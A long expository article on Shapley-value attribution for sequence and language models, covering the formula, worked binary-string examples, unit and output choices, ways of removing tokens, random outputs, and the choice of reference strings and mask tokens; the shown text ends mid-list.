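# Shapley-value attribution for sequence models: coalitions of positions, reference strings and reference distributions

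## How a Shapley value divides a model's output among positions

A sequence model takes a string of symbols and returns a number. The symbols can be words, DNA letters or logged events, and the number can be a probability, a risk score, or 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Shapley-value attribution divides that number among the positions of the string. Each position receives a positive or negative credit, and the credits add up to a known total. The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. It is now a leading way to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model.

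Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, applied the Shapley value to FinBERT, a language model tuned on financial text that returns the probabilities that a passage is positive, neutral or negative in tone. Their score is the positive probability minus the negative one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scores about 0.94, and a bland comparison sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores about −0.04. The Shapley value splits the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

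The definition of the Shapley value depends on a sequence model only through the map it computes from finite strings to real numbers. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) describes sequence models in this way. The same definition therefore covers a recurrent neural network, which reads the string from left to right and updates a vector of numbers at each symbol, and a weighted automaton, which multiplies a start vector, one matrix per symbol, and an end vector.

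### Why removing one symbol at a time misleads

If each symbol adds a fixed amount to the score, we can measure a symbol's contribution by removing it and seeing how far the output falls. When symbols act together, this method can overstate or understate the contribution.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the expression "1 OR 1" to show how removing one position at a time undercounts contributions. Hiding the first 1 leaves the value at 1, so the first 1 looks irrelevant, and so does the second by the same reasoning. Neither symbol gets any credit, although nothing else in the expression could make it true. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar undercount in a team of language-model agents with three roles, whose benchmark credits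 are 3, 11 and 0. Removing one role at a time gives credits of 0, 8 and 0, so six of the fourteen units are missing.

Removing symbols one at a time can overcount their contributions. Let f be a model that returns 1 if a binary string of length 3 contains 11 and 0 otherwise, and let the input be 110, so the output is 1. We remove a symbol by replacing it with the symbol at the same position in a fixed reference string, here 000. Removing the first 1 gives 010 and removing the second gives 100, and the output drops to 0 in both cases. Each 1 therefore seems to account for the whole output, so their contributions add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

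Inserting a single symbol of the input into 000 instead works no better. The results are 100, 010 and 000, which all score 0, so every position gets zero credit.

Both measurements are correct, but each covers only one case. The first 1 contributes 1 when the second 1 is present and 0 when it is absent. Because a symbol's contribution depends on which other symbols are in place, giving each symbol a single number requires some way of averaging over those cases.

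### The formula

The input has n positions, numbered from 1 to n, which form the set N. A coalition S is a subset of N whose positions keep their original symbols, while replacements fill the other positions. A value function v assigns a number to each coalition, in the simplest case the model's output on the resulting input. The marginal contribution of position i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when the original symbol at i is restored.

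The vocabulary comes from games with human players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose daily profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work. Given the profit for every possible turnout, how much of it should each employee get? The Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

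where |S| is the number of positions in S. So the sum runs over every coalition without i, and the factorials are weights. They look arbitrary until one counts orders. Suppose that all n symbols start out replaced and return one at a time, every order being equally likely. There are n! orders. In how many of them does i return just after exactly the members of S? The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders before i, and the other n − |S| − 1 positions in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after it. Multiply the two counts, divide by n!, and the result is the probability that i finds precisely S in place when it arrives. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over random orders of arrival. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised it, recommended this version for calculation. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) he described the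 value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

The weights have a consequence that is easy to miss. Each coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, however many coalitions of that size there are. In a string of ten symbols the empty coalition alone carries weight 1/10, while the 126 coalitions of size four that lack i share another 1/10 and carry 1/1260 each. Individually, then, the nearly empty and the nearly complete strings count for most. (The number of coalitions is 2ⁿ, which is why long strings usually call for estimates.)

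### Coalitions as patterns

Marzouk and de la Higuera write a coalition as a pattern, which is the input with # at every replaced position. For the input abbaa, keeping the second and fourth symbols gives #b#a#. This notation is handier for strings than sets are. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) keeps it and adds two operations. The swap operation puts a symbol in at a single position, so restoring the second symbol of 110 turns 1## into 11#. The do operation fills the # positions from a second string, so 1#0 filled from 000 becomes 100. The filled string is a hybrid string, which the model receives as input.

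In this notation, the marginal contribution of a position is the pattern's value after the swap minus its value before. A pattern also stands for the set of all strings that agree with the symbols it keeps. For example, 1#0 covers 100 and 110. A pattern is itself a string over an alphabet with one extra symbol, so an automaton can read it. Exact algorithms for weighted automata depend on this.

### The credits for 110

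With three positions there are eight coalitions. For the input 110 and the reference string 000 they come out as follows.

| Coalition S | Pattern | Hybrid string | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ### | 000 | 0 |
| {1} | 1## | 100 | 0 |
| {2} | #1# | 010 | 0 |
| {3} | ##0 | 000 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 11# | 110 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 1#0 | 100 | 0 |
| {2,3} | #10 | 010 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 110 | 110 | 1 |

Only {1,2} and {1,2,3} give 1. For n = 3 the formula puts weight 1/3 on the empty coalition, 1/6 on each coalition of one position and 1/3 on the coalition of two. Position 1 contributes nothing to the empty coalition and nothing to {3}. It contributes 1 to {2}, with weight 1/6, and 1 to {2,3}, with weight 1/3. Its credit is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The calculation for position 2 is the same with the roles of the two 1s exchanged, so its credit is also 1/2. Position 3 never changes anything and gets 0. (Over 96,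 a denominator that suits the variants with random replacements, the credits are 48/96, 48/96 and 0/96.)

Counting orders gives the same answer. The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the second of the two 1s is added. Position 1 comes after position 2 in the orders 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1, and before it in the other three.

Shapley's 1967 paper contains essentially the same calculation, using gloves. Each player owns either a right glove or a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing. With one owner on each side, each gets 50 cents, just as each 1 in 110 gets a credit of 1/2. With one right glove and two left ones, Shapley's table gives the owner of the right glove about 67 cents and the owners of the left gloves about 17 cents each. This case matches the input 111 under the same model and reference, where the credits are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The middle 1 corresponds to the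 right glove because it can pair with either neighbour, while the outer 1s cannot pair with each other. Removing one symbol at a time from 111 would give credits of 0, 1 and 0. This resembles the outcome Shapley attributes to a competitive market, where the price of whatever is in oversupply falls to zero. The Shapley credits seem preferable for explaining 111, because the model's output requires at least one outer 1, even though either can be removed alone.

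Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate these credits in another way, which is often the quickest by hand. They define the interaction of a group of positions as the change in value that the group produces over the empty coalition, minus the interactions of all its smaller subgroups. Each interaction is then shared equally among the positions in the group. For 110, the only nonzero interaction is 1, between positions 1 and 2, so each gets a credit of 1/2. For 111, the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} each have an interaction of 1, but the output is also 1, so the interaction of all three positions is 1 − 2 = −1. The middle position therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each outer position gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

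### What the division guarantees

Many other weightings would also have split the model's output on 110 evenly between the two 1s. The usual justification for choosing this average is a theorem from Shapley (1953), *A value for n-person games*, which states three axioms and proves that only one rule satisfies them. Modern accounts tend to list four properties instead: efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity.

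Efficiency means that the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅), the output on the input minus the output (or average output) on the reference. In the example, 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 equals f(110) − f(000). The credits sum to the output itself only when the reference scores zero. Chen and Guo's credits add up to 0.98, the difference between their two sentences' scores, rather than the input's score of 0.94.

By symmetry, two positions get the same credit if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Positions with the same symbol can get different credit. For example, the middle 1 in 111 receives four times as much as either of the others.

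A null player is a position that does not change the value of any coalition, and its credit is zero. Position 3 of 110 is a null player because the input and the reference have the same symbol there, so replacing it changes nothing. The model still depends on the third position, since f(010) is 0 and f(011) is 1. Chen and Guo deliberately begin both of their sentences with "The company reported", so that these shared words get zero credit and the calculation covers only the phrases they want to compare.

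Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its credit for each position is the sum of theirs, and that multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies its credits by the same constant. Chen and Guo use this property for classifiers with several classes. To explain why a text looks more like finance than technology, one can subtract the credits for the technology probability from those for the finance probability, with no further computation. Linearity is the least obviously desirable of the four properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defends it by arguing that attribution forces a linear form on the model anyway, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

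The three-axiom and four-axiom versions of the Shapley value are equivalent. Sobolev's *Shapley value* states the original version, in which efficiency requires that if a coalition T contains everyone who affects the outcome, its members share exactly v(T). Adding a null player to T doesn't change the amount to share, so that player's credit must be zero and a separate null-player axiom is unnecessary.

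### From games to models

Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the features of an input as the players and the change in a classifier's prediction as the amount to divide. Lundberg and Lee (2017) made the approach famous with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They observed that six existing explanation methods all had the same form, a base number plus one credit per feature, and proved that within this form only the Shapley value has three properties at once. Local accuracy requires the base number and the credits to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get no credit. Consistency requires that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

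Their theorem holds for a given "simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed rule that turns a coalition into something the model can evaluate. This condition is important because the model in the example has an output for 110 but none for 11#, since # is not in its alphabet. A company, by contrast, has a profit for each turnout of its staff, at least in principle. Chen and colleagues point out that machine-learning models are not coalitional games by default. Someone has to decide what the absence of a symbol means before there is a v to which the formula and its axioms can apply.

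Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the value function v is often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of attribution, and list three standard candidates. The first fills the positions that are not kept from a single reference. The second averages the output over references drawn at random, without regard to the kept symbols, and the third averages over replacements drawn given those symbols. Because these candidates can give very different credits, each the unique Shapley value of its own v, Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless as an argument for any one of them. They are right that the result cannot justify a choice of v, but their conclusion is slightly too strong, since the theorem still excludes rules such as removing one symbol at a time once v is fixed.

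Even for "1 OR 1", the Shapley values depend on how hidden symbols are replaced. If 0 replaces both symbols, the value rises from 0 to 1 and each symbol gets 1/2. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead let a hidden symbol be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected value with both symbols hidden is then 3/4, so the symbols divide the remaining 1/4 and each gets 1/8. For the input 110, changing the reference from 000 to 001 changes the hybrid string for #1# from 010 to 011 and its value from 0 to 1, but the weights in the formula stay the same.

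## Choosing the units, the output and the way symbols are removed

Before choosing a reference, an analyst has to decide what counts as one position, which number to take from the model, and whether a removed symbol leaves a gap in the string. If the model generates text, that number can differ between runs on the same input.

### What counts as one position

Language models read text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied models that return a probability for each of a few listed answers instead of writing text. In the study's emergency-room notes, a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 can span several tokens. A doctor would want one credit for the whole reading, so Delaunay computed credits mainly for words and used tokens as a check.

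A word's credit need not equal the sum of its tokens' credits. With the reference 000, the three symbols of 111 get 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Suppose the first two symbols form one word and are kept or removed together. The word alone gives 110, which scores 1, and the last symbol alone gives 001, which scores 0. The word therefore gets a credit of 1 and the last symbol gets 0, although the separate credits of the word's two symbols add up to only 5/6.

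The reason is how the Shapley value shares out interactions. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) uses the phrase "raining cats and dogs", with "raining" split into "rain" and "-ing". If a model responds to the idiom only when all five tokens are present, each token gets a fifth of the effect, so "raining" gets 2/5. If the units are words, there are four players, so "raining" gets 1/4. The two calculations disagree only over interactions that involve at least two tokens of the word and at least one token outside it. Zheng and colleagues propose a third credit for a group, which keeps the 2/5 but drops every interaction that involves only part of the group. Applied to the interactions of 111 computed earlier, it gives the first two symbols 1/3. Anyone who reports word credits should therefore state which calculation produced them.

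Larger units require less computation. A passage with 200 tokens in ten sentences has 2²⁰⁰ coalitions of tokens but only 1,024 coalitions of sentences, so the same number of model calls gives a better estimate for sentences. *More Than Words* (2021) compares two ways to compute sentence credits, adding up token credits and treating each sentence as a player from the start.

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) combines several sizes of unit to explain answers drawn from long collections of documents. It first computes credits for whole documents, then for sentences in the documents that matter, and then for words in the sentences that matter. The calculation follows the Owen value, a 1977 extension of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, which averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. For 111 with the first two symbols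 as a group, four of the six orders qualify, and the credits are 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The credits of the two grouped symbols now add up to 1, the credit of the group as a single player. With ten documents and 100 random orders, ordinary token credits took Enouen and colleagues 12 to 20 hours per question. Working from documents down to words, and guessing the model's answer and then checking the guess in one pass, cut this to about an hour. However, the method doesn't compute sentence or word credits within a document whose own credit is small.

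The units also affect comparisons between groups. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) measures how much models that match captions to pictures rely on the text and on the picture, by adding up the absolute credits of the text tokens and of the picture patches separately. Absolute values cannot cancel, so two tokens with credits of 0.3 and −0.3 add 0.6 to the text total, but they might add nothing if treated as one unit. Parcalabescu and Frank cut the picture into roughly as many patches as the caption had tokens, which at least keeps one side from having far more units than the other.

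Some symbols should not be players. Many transformers, the type of network behind most language models, add a classification token to the input and compute their answer from it. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) exclude such tokens from the players. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) study models that answer a question from a document, and they never replace the question because it determines how the model should process the document. A symbol that always stays gets no credit, and other symbols may get more. If position 1 of the string 110 always stays, the empty coalition gives 100, which scores 0, and position 2 gets a credit of 1 instead of 1/2.

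### Which number to explain

A classifier usually returns a probability, p. People often convert it to a log-probability, log p, or to log-odds (also called a logit), log(p/(1 − p)), before they compute credits. Enouen and colleagues define v_p(S) as the probability of an output when the model receives only the tokens in S, with a padding token in every other place, and v_ℓ(S) as the logarithm of that probability. The two always rise and fall together, but they can give tokens different shares of the credit, because the Shapley value averages differences and a logarithm changes the relative sizes of those differences.

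Suppose that a model returns these probabilities for the input abc:

| Pattern | Probability | Logarithm to base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ### | 1/64 | −6 |
| a## | 1/64 | −6 |
| #b# | 8/64 | −3 |
| ##c | 1/64 | −6 |
| ab# | 8/64 | −3 |
| a#c | 32/64 | −1 |
| #bc | 16/64 | −2 |
| abc | 32/64 | −1 |

With probabilities, the credits of a, b and c are 21/128, 12/128 and 29/128, so b comes last. With logarithms they are 7/6, 13/6 and 10/6, and b comes first. Adding b to the empty pattern raises the probability by only 7/64, but this is three of the five doublings that separate the empty pattern from the full input. (The model that looks for 11 is immune to this, because its output takes only two values and any conversion stretches every difference by the same factor.)

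Delaunay makes a good case for log-odds when a model is nearly certain. A medical note might contain two warning signs, either of which would justify immediate care. Removing one might lower the log-odds substantially, from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. To test whether this matters, Delaunay planted rules in the models' instructions, for example that a harmless note counts as urgent if it contains either of two code words. Shapley-based calculations with log-odds recovered the interaction between the code words in 89.3% to 100% of such either-or cases, depending on the model, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% with probabilities. When the rule required both words, log-odds and probabilities did about equally well. Both can be computed from the same model outputs, so using both requires no extra model runs.

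Log-odds can also mislead. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts for about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, although only the second would change most decisions. The credits add up to a difference in log-odds, and no single credit can be converted into percentage points. Probabilities seem better for someone who wants to know why a score crossed a threshold, and log-odds for someone who wants to find all the evidence that a confident model used.

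For a model that writes text, one option is to fix an answer in advance and compute its probability after each hybrid prompt. Enouen and colleagues wanted to avoid fixing the answer, so they had the model write one for every coalition, always taking the most likely next token. They add the units in random order, and whenever the answer changes, the unit just added gets a point towards the new answer. Each answer has its own set of credits. For one question, they could trace the model's main answer, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, to particular words, and the runner-up, Marie Curie, to the fifth passage. Because the method counts gains but not losses, an answer that appears, vanishes and returns as units are added earns two points for a net change of one, so these credits need not satisfy efficiency.

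Another option is to score each coalition by how similar the model's response is to its response to the full prompt, as in *TokenSHAP* (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025). *llmSHAP* turns each response into a vector with a separate model and uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Comparing responses works with any chatbot, even one that doesn't provide probabilities. But the credits then measure contributions to closeness to the original wording, as judged by the separate model, and a small difference in wording can reverse a recommendation. *TokenSHAP* also averages differently from the Shapley formula. It subtracts the average score of the sampled coalitions without a token from the average score of those with it. If every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, this estimates the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value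 that weights all coalitions equally and lacks efficiency. For 111, the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4.

### Deleting, replacing or blocking

Deleting a symbol shortens the string and moves everything after it one place to the left. This can create patterns that the input never contained. Take 101, which scores 0 because its two 1s are apart. Deleting the 0 leaves 11, which scores 1, whereas replacing symbols from the reference 000 can never produce 11. The credits, over 96, show how much depends on this choice:

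| Input | Replacing from 000 | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 48, 48, 0 | 48, 48, 0 |
| 111 | 16, 64, 16 | 32, 32, 32 |
| 101 | 0, 0, 0 | 16, −32, 16 |

Deleting any one symbol of 111 leaves 11, so the middle symbol loses its advantage. The 0 in 101 gets negative credit, which is reasonable if the question is what keeps the two 1s apart. Deletion therefore suits inputs in which a missing symbol would leave a shorter string, such as a log in which an event never happened. It works poorly if the model gives each position a fixed meaning, and it is impossible if the model accepts only one input length.

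Language models react to the shift as well. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), the word "metric" places an attention weight of 0.07 on "amazing". Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Deleting the "is" between the two words raises the weight to 0.12, while replacing "is" with a token for unknown words raises it only to 0.08. But replacement may insert a symbol unfamiliar to the model. Delaunay notes that the mask token did not appear in the initial training of the models in the audit, and therefore tested deletion as well.

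In a transformer, symbols can also be removed by blocking attention to them. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) leaves the removed tokens in the input but blocks the remaining tokens from attending to them in every layer, so no information about the removed tokens can reach the output and the remaining tokens keep their positions. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give. It also can't be applied to weighted automata or recurrent networks without attention, because they have no attention weights to block.

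Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on each of two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. Blocking attention and inserting a mask token reduced accuracy least. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more with deletion than with blocked attention. Hase and colleagues take a larger fall as a sign that the altered input is less like the training data. That is plausible, but part of the gap could arise because a mask token shows where words are missing and how many, while deletion removes this information. As a remedy, they included inputs with missing tokens in the training data. This raised accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between methods, but lowered accuracy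 on complete inputs by 0.7 points on average.

How symbols are removed may matter less for ranking explanation methods than for individual credits. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compares blocking attention with inserting random replacement tokens in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Random tokens made the explanations slightly less faithful for GPT-2 and made little difference for Mistral 7B, and the ranking of the explanation methods did not change for either model. Replacement is the only technique here that preserves length and order for someone who can only send strings to a model and read its output, but they must still choose which symbol to insert.

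### When the model's output is random

Chatbots usually pick each token at random from a distribution, so a coalition doesn't have a single value. Naudot and colleagues worked out which properties of the Shapley value still hold when values are random. Their test case was a prompt that lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely disease. The symptoms are the players, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed.

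| Procedure | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output each time a coalition occurs | no | if observed | if observed |
| One stored output per coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Removing one feature at a time | no | yes | yes |

Efficiency depends on terms canceling when the credits are summed. With two positions, v({1}) enters the credit of position 1 with weight +1/2 and the credit of position 2 with weight −1/2. If the model produces different outputs for {1} in the two calculations, with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the sum of the credits is off by 0.1, even if every other score repeats exactly.

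"If observed" is a weak condition because it guarantees a symptom zero credit only when the sampled scores with and without it match in every coalition. A symptom that has no effect on the distribution of answers will usually fail this condition by chance and receive some credit. Storing outputs doesn't fix this, because the coalitions with and without the symptom still have separate random outputs. Storing does make the properties hold exactly for one stored set of outputs, but Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is. It is sensible to average several outputs for each coalition, store the averages, and repeat the whole calculation to see how much the credits change. Averaging without storing reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency. Storing outputs also reduces the number of calls needed for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024.

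The sliding window needs even fewer model calls. It computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, keeps all the others in place, and averages each feature's credits over the windows that contain it. With ten features and windows of three, this takes at most 64 calls. For the string 110 and windows of two, the first window gives each 1 a credit of 1/2, and the second gives the middle symbol a credit of 1. The averages are 1/2, 3/4 and 0, which add up to 5/4 instead of 1, and the two 1s get different credits although they play identical roles. Naudot and colleagues prove the same failures with a game of four features, but their arithmetic omits the features outside the window. Including them changes the credits to 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, and both failures remain.

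In an experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, credits from stored outputs stayed closest to those from new outputs as the number of symptoms varied. Removing one symptom at a time was the least stable method, and the window method fell in between. This was one small test on one model, and the credits from new outputs, which served as the standard, were themselves random.

### Shapley values of a different game

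All of these procedures run the model on coalitions. Some methods with "Shapley" in their name or description avoid this by computing exact Shapley values for a different game that requires less computation, which Eggen and colleagues call a proxy game. In one of their proxy games, each token has a number based on the attention from the classification token to it and on how strongly that attention affects the output. A coalition's value is the sum of its tokens' numbers, so each token's Shapley value is its own number, and averaging over coalitions does not change it.

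*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the tokens in a source text that support a given token in a model's response. For each source token, it stores the token itself and a hidden state, which is a vector that a language model computes from the preceding words. It finds the stored vectors closest to the one for the response token. A coalition of source tokens scores 1 if a vote among its nearest members yields the response token, and 0 otherwise. The language model never runs on a reduced text, so the stored vectors still reflect words that a coalition leaves out.

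This game has exact Shapley values that take little time to compute, but only a source token identical to the response token can receive positive credit. A "not" that reverses the model's answer gets no positive credit unless the response token is also "not". The method is well suited to finding where an answer came from. On 1,319 questions with marked sources, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a simple comparison of hidden states. It did less well when Xiao and colleagues tested influence on the model directly, by removing the sentences with the most credit from news articles and measuring how far the log-probability of the model's original summary fell. The drop was 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the language model's behaviour on 64 versions of the text with random parts removed.

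## Choosing a single reference string

Suppose that one fixed string r supplies every replacement. For an input x, the value function is then

v(S) = f(x_S; r_{N∖S})

The value of a coalition S is the model's output on the hybrid string that has the input's symbols at the positions in S and the reference's symbols everywhere else. Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley value of this game baseline Shapley. The earlier credits for the input 110 with the reference 000 are an example.

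By efficiency, the credits add up to f(x) − f(r). They explain why the model returned this output rather than its output on the reference, so changing the reference changes what they explain. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Their method, DeepLIFT, traces the difference between the two outputs back through a neural network in one pass. It quickly approximates baseline Shapley values, so its users must also choose a reference, and much of the practical experience with references comes from these users.

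### Four references for one input

The table gives the credits for the input 110 when the model looks for 11.

| Reference | Output on the reference | Credits over 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 48, 48, 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 32, 80, −16 |
| 011 | 1 | 48, 0, −48 |
| 111 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

With the reference 111, the first two positions hold a 1 whether we keep them or not. The only hybrid strings are 110 and 111, and both score 1, so every credit is 0. These credits are correct for this reference because the model returns the same output for both strings, but they don't show that the output is independent of the two 1s.

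The reference 011 also scores 1, so the credits again add up to 0, but this time they are not all 0. Position 2 holds a 1 in both strings, so it gets 0, although the input would not contain 11 without it. Varying the other two positions gives four hybrid strings, 011, 111, 010 and 110, of which only 010 scores 0. Restoring the 1 at position 1 raises the value from 0 to 1 if position 3 already has its original 0, and changes nothing otherwise, so position 1 gets 1/2. Restoring the 0 at position 3 lowers the value from 1 to 0 if position 1 still has the reference's 0, and changes nothing otherwise, so position 3 gets −1/2.

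As with position 3 and the reference 000, this zero only reflects that the input and the reference agree. A position that the model ignores gets zero for every reference. (Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel.)

One way to avoid automatic zeros is to choose a reference that differs from the input everywhere, such as 001. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) discuss a version of this that uses the example in the data set furthest from the input. They reject it because the explanations then depend on the data set in a misleading way. Such a reference can also create accidental patterns. In the small example, the hybrid string for #1# is 011, whose 11 combines one symbol from the input with one from the reference. Neither string has 11 in those two places, but the pair helps raise the middle credit from 1/2 to 5/6.

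### Padding tokens and zero vectors

The simplest candidates are symbols that seem to stand for nothing. Language models have a padding token, which fills out shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length. It is easy to insert at any position, but software normally also sends the model an attention mask, which lists the positions to ignore. If the analyst marks the replaced positions in the mask, padding amounts to blocking attention. Otherwise, the model processes the padding token like a word, which it may never have done in training. These two choices define different value functions, so stating only that padding was used leaves the value function ambiguous.

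*DeltaTrace* (2026) divides the score of a language model's stored response among the tokens of a source text, using the end-of-sequence token as the reference for all of them. This token is common in most language models' training data, but it marks the end of a text there rather than a missing word. The method's positive and negative credits indicate support and opposition only relative to this reference.

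Neural networks turn each symbol into a vector, so another option is to replace the vector with zeros. DNA models usually encode A as 1000, C as 0100, G as 0010 and T as 0001, and 0000 stands for an unknown letter, N. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* uses a reference string of 1,000 Ns.

The meaning of zero depends on the encoding, even though zero looks like the absence of information. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender. If the data code male as 0, a man's gender gets zero credit against an all-zero reference. If they code male as 1, and the model's coefficients change to keep its predictions the same, his gender gets a credit of −10.

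The same thing can happen in a DNA model. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds 3 for an A, 1 for a C and 0 for a G or T. Subtracting 1 from all four weights and adding 1 to the unit's constant term leaves the result for every real letter unchanged, because each letter is encoded as one 1 and three 0s. But the zero vector now produces 1 instead of 0. So two networks can give the same output for every DNA sequence but different outputs for the reference, and hence different credits.

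*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) makes this adjustment deliberately. The zero vector then gives each first-layer unit the average of its values for the four letters, here (3 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so zero at least has a definite meaning. But the later layers are not linear, so the output on the all-zero reference can still be far from the average output on DNA.

### Does a mask token mean "no information"?

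Two papers from 2026 disagree about mask tokens. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how trivial changes to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", alter the interactions between the words of a multiple-choice question. They ran 50 open models on versions of each question with different words masked. They argue that a mask token gives a "clean and consistent baseline" because it removes a word's meaning without adding the artificial information that zeros and averages can introduce.

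Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, hold that a mask means "no information at this position" only to a model that learned this meaning in training. For any other model, the output on a masked text partly reflects how the model copes with strange input. They therefore count a replacement as valid only if the model's training included or explicitly prepared it for such replacements. (They have a stake in the matter, since the paper presents their own model, Steerling-8B, whose training did include masks.)

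Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. Such a model is trained to restore texts in which each token has been masked with some probability t, which ranges from 0 (the text is intact) to 1 (every token is masked). This training suits Shapley values unusually well because, if training draws t uniformly from that range, every number of masks is equally likely, and the Shapley formula also gives equal weight to every coalition size. Almost fully masked texts would be unfamiliar to a model trained with only a few masks per sentence, and those texts count heavily in the Shapley values.

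Madsen and colleagues have the better argument, and the details of the opposing study by Qin and colleagues support it. Most of the study's 50 models never learned to use a mask token. Qin and colleagues substituted the token for unknown words where a model had one, and otherwise mostly a padding or end-of-text token, which is hardly one consistent baseline. In Qwen3, they used an image-padding token for the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models and the end-of-text token for the others. Because the reference changes with model size, comparisons between sizes within Qwen3 are hard to interpret. However, their finding that larger models are less sensitive to formatting also holds for Qwen2.5, where all sizes had the same token.

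Experiments by Hase and colleagues support the same conclusion. After they trained models on inputs with missing tokens, the method of removing tokens made little difference.

Training makes the model familiar with the mask token but does not make the token neutral. A mask still indicates that some word belongs in that position, and a classifier may strongly favour one class when its input is all masks, which a single run can check.

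### Neutral and contrasting texts

A reference can also be an ordinary text. The input then contains no strange tokens, and a reader can see what is being compared. Chen and Guo used this approach for financial sentences, including one that describes the lender Upstart as follows: "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." The reference is the same sentence without "AI" and "lending". BART, a general-purpose language model, estimates the probability that the company belongs to each of several sectors.

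| Words kept | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| lending | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For the technology sector, adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so its credit is about 0.55. "Lending" gets about −0.22. For finance, "AI" gets −0.31 and "lending" gets 0.48. All four texts are sentences that someone might write, so the model's outputs on them are easy to take seriously.

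Chen and Guo also asked whether baseline Shapley values respect what financial experts expect of an explanation. They proved that the values satisfy several conditions:

- If a phrase scores at least as high as its replacement in every context, its credit is not negative.
- If we swap a phrase for one that scores at least as high in every context, its credit does not fall.
- If strengthening a phrase step by step has a diminishing effect in every context, the credits show the same pattern. This also holds for increasing effects.
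- If keeping one phrase and replacing another always scores at least as high as the reverse, the first phrase gets at least as much credit.
- If a phrase raises one model's output at least as much as another's in every context, its credit is at least as high for that model.

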